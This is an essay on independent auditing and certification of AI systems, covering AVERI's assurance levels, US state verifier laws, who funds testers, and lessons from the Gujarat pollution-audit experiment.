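The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits of frontier developers but does not carry them out. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a non-profit think tank trying to make auditing effective and universal.

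AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million by its launch, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. It accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash (TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026)). Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, and Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers. Both donors would benefit if audits became common. AVERI avoids one conflict of interest because it does not audit anyone and so gains no clients from the standards it writes.

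AVERI defines an audit more broadly than a model test. The auditor checks a developer's claims about safety and security against private evidence, and compares its practices with relevant standards. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage argues for auditing the organisation instead of each model, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a test at release would miss any harm the model did in that time.

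Brundage and more than 30 co-authors set out four "AI Assurance Levels" in a paper published with the launch. The levels run from limited to very high assurance, and the auditor sees more at each one (*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*).

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The system and some private information, for a short period | Whether specific claims about the system hold up, if the developer's information is honest |
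| 2, moderate | More internal records and staff, over a longer period | Whether the developer's wider practices support its claims |
| 3, high | Much deeper access, with less reliance on the developer's own account | Whether the claims hold up against evidence the auditor has checked directly |
| 4, very high | Continuous access, with methods designed to detect deception | Whether the claims hold up even if the developer tries to mislead the auditor |

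A developer's assurance that it never trains on prompts from government users illustrates how the levels differ. At level 1, an auditor might read the policy and check the product's settings. At level 2, the auditor could interview the engineers who prepare training data and ask for their records. At level 3, the auditor could search the data directly, but would still have to trust that the company had handed over all of it. Level 4 is for cases where that trust would be unwise, such as an agreement between rival governments.

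Most current outside testing is at or near level 1. METR's 2026 risk report went somewhat further because it covered internal models and practices, but its silent exit and redactions would be hard to accept in a formal audit. The levels are useful mainly because they would stop a company from using the same word for three days of testing and a year of inspection. A government buyer could ask for level 1 for a drafting tool and level 2 for an agent with access to tax records.

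### Licensed private verifiers

An audit standard doesn't specify who may call themselves an auditor. Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI* proposes that a government set safety goals and license private "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) to work out the technical criteria. Developers could seek certification voluntarily and choose among the licensed IVOs. Fathom presents this as a middle way between detailed regulation and no regulation.

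Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the idea in California in 2025 with SB 813. The early bill required prospective verifiers to submit a plan for assessing models and monitoring them afterwards, and let the state revoke a verifier's status if it lost its independence. The January 2026 version added a California AI Standards and Safety Commission (BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*). Under the bill that the legislature passed on 30 August, the state will qualify and designate organisations with the expertise to assess AI systems, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

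Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive). Under the two laws, an organisation that misbehaves could lose its official status, which addresses a gap in Britain's plan to certify individual testers.

Illinois made outside audits compulsory for the large developers its law covers. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described this as the only third-party audit requirement in any American AI law. The auditor must be independent and experienced, have access to all the material it needs, and follow the developer's security rules.

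| Place | Measure | Status by late 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813 | Signed in September | State designates verifiers |
| California | AB 1405 | Signed in September | Registry and standards for auditors |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted | Compulsory outside audits |
| Virginia | SB 384 and HB 797 | Signed in April | Study of licensing |
| Connecticut | HB 5222 | Passed by the legislature | Voluntary pilot |
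| US Congress | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Federal licences for verifiers |

The Virginia law that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed only requires a legislative commission to evaluate the idea of licensing verifiers, although LegiList's *SB 384* (2026) summarises a bill under which verifiers would apply for a licence. Fathom (2026) reports that the law passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, which probably reflects the appeal of a study more than support for licensing.

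Connecticut's pilot would let verifiers assess products against standards set by the state (Fathom). Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) does not list the bill among enacted laws, so it is unclear whether it took effect. Ohio legislators have also considered a voluntary scheme. Fathom's Lauren Wilson described certification to them as a "green check" that buyers could recognise, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI*.

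The federal draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give verifiers the most responsibility. The US testing centre would license them, and large frontier developers would hire them for continuing oversight of catastrophic risks. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would have to notify the US attorney general and participating states, who could go to court (Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). FedRAMP assessors have no comparable duty. A developer may dismiss a verifier that reports it, so the licensing body would need to protect verifiers from dismissal.

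### The dispute over legal protection

Developers need a reason to seek voluntary certification. The early version of SB 813 would have let them use the certificate as a defence in a lawsuit if a certified model injured someone or damaged property. Fathom has also promoted a softer version, in which a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

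A patient who follows a chatbot's advice, takes the wrong dose and sues the developer would normally have to show that the company was careless. If the developer's certificate created a presumption against her, she would also have to rebut that presumption, and most of the evidence she needs would be in the company's files. It is unclear whether certification under California's final law still gives developers any such protection.

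Supporters argue that without such a benefit few developers would volunteer, and that courts would otherwise have to decide what counts as reasonable care for a technology few judges understand. They add that expert verifiers could update their criteria faster than a legislature can change a law. Critics object that injured people would bear the losses from a certifier's mistake. They also expect verifiers to compete for developers' business, and a reputation for leniency could attract clients.

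The critics have the better argument for now. The best available test of a frontier model can give a time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on one scoring rule, so a certificate is a weak basis for taking away someone's legal claim. The state could start by letting courts consider the certificate as one piece of evidence, and reconsider stronger protection once it has several years of results. Developers would have less incentive to seek certification, but Illinois has shown that a legislature can require the audit instead.

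### Assurance laboratories for health care

People in American health care tried to build a similar system earlier. In December 2023, Nigam Shah of Stanford, John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues, including two federal health officials, published a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* for a nationwide network of health AI assurance laboratories. The laboratories would test AI tools on patient data from different places, because most small hospitals have neither the staff nor the data to test the tools well themselves.

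A tool can perform very differently in two hospitals even if its error rates are the same. Take an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that catches 80% of patients who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. At a large hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it produces 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of alerts are right. At a smaller hospital where only 20 of 1,000 have it, it produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are right. Nurses there may soon ignore the alert. A network could test the tool on both populations, but each hospital would still need to check its own results.

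The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, universities and technology companies, took up the proposal. In 2024 it published a draft scheme for certifying laboratories, based partly on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory would have to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers of the tools it tested.

Disclosing conflicts of interest did not satisfy the critics. Mayo and other leading hospitals develop AI tools and were also among the most likely to host testing laboratories, while Microsoft and Google belonged to the coalition. A start-up selling a sepsis alert might have to hand its product to a hospital that was developing its own. Even after declaring this interest, the hospital could delay the test, judge the product harshly or learn from its design. Republican members of Congress raised such concerns in 2024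 and warned that large organisations could use the scheme to shut out smaller competitors.

These objections were fair, but CHAI could have addressed most of them with a stricter rule. It could have barred laboratories from testing products that competed with their hosts' own, and let developers appeal to a second laboratory. This would have been difficult in the narrowest specialities, where nearly every qualified hospital may have a competing interest.

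The Trump administration rejected the arrangement in 2025. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said the coalition did not speak for the government, and federal officials opposed giving it a regulatory role. Without federal backing, hospitals and developers did not have to use a certified laboratory.

CHAI turned to voluntary guidance. In September 2025, it and the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published advice on using AI responsibly, including local testing and continued monitoring. The Joint Commission could eventually make these practices a condition of accreditation. A small hospital would still have to find the experts and patient data that the laboratories were supposed to provide.

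## How payment and oversight shape what a tester reports

Critics of the American health laboratories did not trust hospitals to judge their competitors' products. Most other testers of LLMs also depend on someone who cares about the result and who can influence the report without asking for anything dishonest. A tester who hopes to work with a developer again may use milder wording or drop a test that was going badly.

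The table compares the main testers. "Access" means whatever the tester needs to do the work, such as an unreleased model or an agency's records.

| Tester | Money | Access | Decision to publish | Power to act on a bad result | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO and New York City Comptroller | Taxpayers | Agency records by law; products on public sale | The tester | Can only recommend | Congress; city voters |
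| US civilian agencies | Taxpayers | Contract with the vendor | The agency | Can stop using the product | OMB, inspectors general, GAO |
| FedRAMP assessors (3PAOs) | Vendor | Vendor | Findings reach agencies through the vendor's record | None; FedRAMP decides | A2LA and FedRAMP |
| Pentagon's operational test office | Taxpayers | Law, for major programmes | Reports to Congress | Can hold up full production of a weapon | Congress |
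| CAISSI | Taxpayers | Developers' consent, or open weights | The administration | None | Congress |
| NSA's classified programme | Taxpayers | Developers' consent | Results are secret | Can label a model but not block it | No outside assessor |
| AISI | Taxpayers | Developers' consent, or open weights | AISI, under ministers | None | Parliament |
| Private testers in Britain | Client | Client | Client | None | Voluntary code in preparation |
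| Accredited testers in Singapore | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer and tester together | None | AI Verify Foundation |
| EU notified bodies | Provider | Law | No duty to publish full reports | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate | National authorities, Commission |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Law | The Commission | Can fine the developer | EU courts |
| METR | Donors | Developers' consent | METR, but developers can block confidential material | None | No formal body |
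| Apollo Research | Developers' fees, investors | Developers' consent | Depends on the contract | None | No formal body |

Of the bodies that test LLMs, only the EU's notified bodies and AI Office have both a legal right of access and real power over a product that fails. GAO can publish what it likes but cannot take a product out of use. A US agency can drop a product, but the officials who chose it may not want to hear that they chose badly.

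Funding and access can both influence what testers of frontier models report. Taxes fund AISI, donations fund METR and developers' fees partly fund Apollo, but a developer can refuse all three access to its models.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditing arrangements by this kind of independence. Self-review is the lowest level, followed by review by a second team that answers to the same managers. Next is an outside organisation that the audited company pays, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms work. At the highest level, the auditor is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has an enforceable right of access. The AI Office's contractors probably come closest to this.

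### Where the money comes from

A publicly funded tester doesn't need developers' money, but politicians can cut its budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's current allocation at $10 million a year. The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. The director before that lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. Two former officials also told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics worry that officials could tone down its findings to please the industry. Politicians can also leave a report unpublished, which is easier than changing its numbers, as the halt in June showed.

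A developer that pays for its own test can hire a different tester next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditors who compete for such contracts may start "rubber stamping" whatever they receive without noticing their own bias. The same problem could soon arise under federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill succeeds the draft Great American AI Act and keeps its licensed verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under this and similar schemes, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

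When a deployer pays for a test, the payment is less likely to distort the tester's report if the deployer has not yet committed to the tool. Before a hospital signs a contract for an AI tool, it wants to hear about the faults because it can still negotiate or walk away. Once it has announced the tool and trained its nurses, bad news is embarrassing and expensive, so a tester who wants more work from the hospital has a reason to play down the faults. Public bodies should therefore commission outside tests before they commit to a tool.

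A tester funded by philanthropy has no paying customer, and METR goes further by refusing money from AI companies. But a foundation that gives money because it fears disaster may be more impressed by a tester who finds dangers than by one who finds none. There is no sign that METR exaggerates dangers for this reason, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its competitors. Grants also end, and Tech Policy Press published the view that philanthropic money is too unpredictable to support large-scale testing.

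The last source of support is free access or free labour. Developers give testers access to models and tokens, and some testing firms, like those in Singapore's pilot, work for deployers without charge, perhaps hoping for paid work later. Neither appears as income in a tester's accounts, so a rule against taking companies' money does not cover them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model risk losing access and facing legal threats.

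### The Gujarat pollution-audit trial

All of these pressures are plausible, but their effect on what testers write is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know the true result. The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid, then measured the pollution again themselves.

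Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. A private auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The written rules looked fairly strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

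Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

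1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of doing the work properly.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

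The backchecks showed that under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants underreported pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, whereas the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as below the legal limit.

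The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, though suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants where they were assigned at random and paid centrally than at plants that had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

Plants with the new kind of auditor also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% cut in emissions. This result is less solid than the one on false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants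 made most of the improvement, probably because Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also think the changes depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more can go on inventing numbers if nobody checks their work. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their own auditors.

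According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development policy, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, and the new scheme began in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one, and the plant pays a fixed price. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules for environmental audits. However, the rules leave fees to later guidelines and also mention audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project, so some companies may still be able to choose their auditor.

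### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, including 42 in the first year, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on testing the safety of frontier AI. The organisations that employ them specialise, and if only two can test for biological risks, choosing between them at random changes little. Random assignment is better suited to testing ordinary chatbots. Singapore found 16 testing firms for its pilot and could easily have matched them to deployers at random.

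Pollution is also simpler to measure. A limit on particles has a unit and a number, and engineers can repeat a reading with the same instrument. Two honest testers can disagree widely about an LLM, so a large gap between their results would not prove that somebody cheated. METR's range for one model, for example, ran from 11 to more than 270 hours. But LLMs are easier to check in one way, because a second tester can send the same thousand questions to a chatbot in an afternoon without visiting anyone, provided the developer has kept the same version available.

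Auditors in Gujarat mostly cheated by reporting false numbers. A lenient AI tester doesn't need to, because it can ask easy questions and report the answers accurately. Repeating the test with the same questions would confirm the result, so whoever checks the tester must write some questions of their own.

Finally, Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of them. An American or British developer whose model does badly in a safety test faces no similar penalty. More honest reports would still help a government decide what to buy, but on their own they might not make the models safer.

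### The price of honesty

A rough calculation shows why a client's power to choose its tester matters so much. Suppose a testing firm has a client whose future business is worth $500,000. The client's chatbot fails its test, and the firm believes an honest report has a 60% chance of driving the client away. An honest report would therefore cost the firm $300,000 on average. If the firm passes the chatbot instead, it has a 10% chance of being caught and penalised.

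Let q be the chance of losing the client, V the value of its business, c the chance of being caught and F the penalty. For a firm that cares only about money, honesty pays when the expected penalty is larger than the expected loss:

c × F > q × V, so F > (q × V) / c

Here the penalty must exceed $300,000 / 0.1, or $3 million. Few testing firms could pay that much, and a firm that would go bankrupt at $1 million has little reason to fear a larger fine.

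Random assignment with central payment removes the $300,000 cost, because the client can no longer take its business elsewhere. The firm may still be tempted to skip the work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking proper readings cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per plant than not taking them, slightly more than the extra pay they received. If a careful test of the chatbot costs $40,000 more than a careless one, the firm still gains by doing the careless test unless someone is likely to notice.

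| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed to outweigh the lost client | Penalty needed to outweigh $40,000 of skipped work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 million | $800,000 |
| 10% | $3 million | $400,000 |
| 20% | $1.5 million | $200,000 |
| 50% | $600,000 | $80,000 |

The numbers are invented, and many testers would be honest without any penalty. But the table suggests that governments should put more effort into checking than into raising fines. If they backchecked 20% of tests, the rate used in Gujarat, and each backcheck caught any false pass, a $200,000 penalty would be enough to deter a careless test under random assignment. The penalty could also be loss of accreditation, which would cost a firm that earns $2 million a year from testing far more than $200,000.

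### What accreditation can catch

Accreditors use different international standards for different jobs, and four sets of requirements could apply to AI.

| Standard | Who it is for | Example with an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Measuring how often a chatbot misstates benefits law |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Judging whether a cloud service's security works, as FedRAMP's assessors do |
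| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services | Certifying that a chatbot meets a published standard |
| ISO/IEC 42006, with 17021-1 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Checking that a developer has proper procedures for managing risk |

A good accreditor would notice if a laboratory had unqualified staff or could not say how uncertain its results were. It might well have caught the testing firm in Singapore's pilot that got its statistics wrong. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier must also give the final certification decision to people who did not test the product, so that it isn't made by someone who has spent weeks working with the client.

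ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of these written for AI. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). According to ISO, auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles matters such as data quality and risk. The standard should make ISO/IEC 42001 certificates more reliable, but a ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot gives correct answers still needs a laboratory to test it.

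These standards all allow a client to choose and pay its tester. They require the tester to be impartial, and accreditors check for bias, usually by reading a sample of files and watching some of the work. These checks can miss a tester that asked easy questions, because its files can still look orderly. Gujarat also certified its auditors, but their reports were largely false.

### Repeat tests by somebody else

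Repeating a test is the most direct way to catch false numbers and careless marking. This requires less trust than accreditation, because the second tester can compare results without judging anyone's character.

The second tester must first check that the product has not changed. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool called stampr-AI, which looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint". Agencies could use a similar tool to decide when an old test result no longer applies.

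A second opinion is also worth less if both testers have the same blind spots. This can easily happen when a tester uses an LLM to mark another LLM's answers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that a fault which one model misses is likely to escape an auditor built on the same model. If a developer's own checks miss a fault with probability p_A, an AI auditor misses it with probability p_B, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

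p_A × p_B + ρ × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. An agency should therefore ask which model marked the test, and have part of it marked again, preferably by people, or otherwise by a model from a different developer.

Independent researchers can also do repeat tests, and for some questions their lack of special treatment is an advantage. For example, a developer may watch for customers who spread a harmful project over several accounts, and a tester the developer is expecting cannot tell whether this monitoring works. But the terms of service may forbid such a test. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to legally protect researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices, which would cost governments almost nothing.

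### Legislatures, state auditors and information law

Legislatures and state auditors mostly catch problems in how public bodies use or describe tests. New York's comptroller found that the city had calculated its chatbot's accuracy from the wrong total, and British MPs found that ministries had published only a few dozen records of their AI tools. An accreditor would have had no reason to look for either problem. But such audits may arrive a year or more after the problem began, and the agency can ignore the recommendations.

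Legislators can also question a tester that stops publishing. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems, ABC News reported. The centre has not yet resumed publishing reports on American models. Congress could go further and require publication by law or make it a condition of the centre's funding.

Freedom of information laws let citizens request contracts, test plans and correspondence, which can reveal that a test never took place or that officials ignored the result. The laws are less useful for obtaining the tests themselves, because agencies can withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets, and a private tester's files usually can't be obtained this way. The Information reported that the White House did not release its key documents on the federal testing framework even after a lawsuit.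 An agency could avoid many of these disputes by requiring a publishable summary in the contract for each test.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can punish a tester whose carelessness hurts someone. Liability applies even to cases that nobody thought to check in advance, and the damages can be large enough to matter in the calculation above. But lawsuits are slow, as the PIP breast-implant case showed. Claimants also have to know that a faulty AI system caused the harm, and many people who are wrongly refused a government benefit will never find that out.

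Some new laws give the certified company an advantage in court. Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. According to AI Frontiers, certificates from these verifiers will help a company defend itself but won't protect it completely. This makes it more important that an injured person can also sue a careless verifier.

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would assess the risk and would lose its own money if it rated that risk too low. Brundage and colleagues also consider insurers natural employers for auditors because they profit from accurate estimates of risk.

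Insurance is a good idea for harms that lead to lawsuits, such as a faulty agent that deletes a customer's files. It works less well for disasters that cost more than the insurer could pay, or for harm that never leads to a claim. If a chatbot discourages 5,000 people from applying for housing support and none of them sues, the insurer loses nothing. Insurers also have few past losses to base premiums on. Governments could require insurance, but they would still need their own tests for harms to the people who are least likely to sue.

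### Pooled fees and the problem of the state as paymaster

A common fund would pay testers centrally, as in Gujarat. In the version that Tech Policy Press published in 2025, frontier developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies would each contribute about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a big American company pays its financial auditors. A $50 million contribution would be five times CAISSI's yearly allocation.

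The fund, rather than the developers, would select and pay the testers, and an independent non-profit would manage it. Testers would have to stop testing a company's models after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference. These rules are sensible, but a company that dislikes its results can stop paying into a voluntary fund, whereas a levy set in law would be harder to avoid.

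A levy, however, would involve the state, which wants its favoured technology companies to succeed and may already have bought the product under test. The events at CAISSI make this a serious objection. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) also found that the Commerce Department, to which CAISSI belongs, had removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The removal is concerning, though it is unclear whether it affects the testing of AI models.

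The objection is a reason to limit what the state does with the money. A tax authority could collect the levy at a rate that only the legislature can change. A separate body, whose members serve long terms and come from more than one party, could license the testers and assign them at random. The testers could publish a summary without permission, after removing details that would help an attacker. A minister would then have to change the law publicly to abolish the system, and could not quietly replace one awkward tester.

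Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives work. The US government could produce some through FedRAMP, which already has accredited assessors and a common set of requirements. FedRAMP could let half of its new applicants choose an assessor, as they do now, and randomly assign one to the other half, paying the assigned assessors a fixed fee from a central pool. A second assessor could then repeat a fifth of the checks in both groups. Vendors would reasonably object that a new assessor needs time to learn their systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits, and three years would probably give an assessor enough time to learn a system without growing too close to the people who run it.
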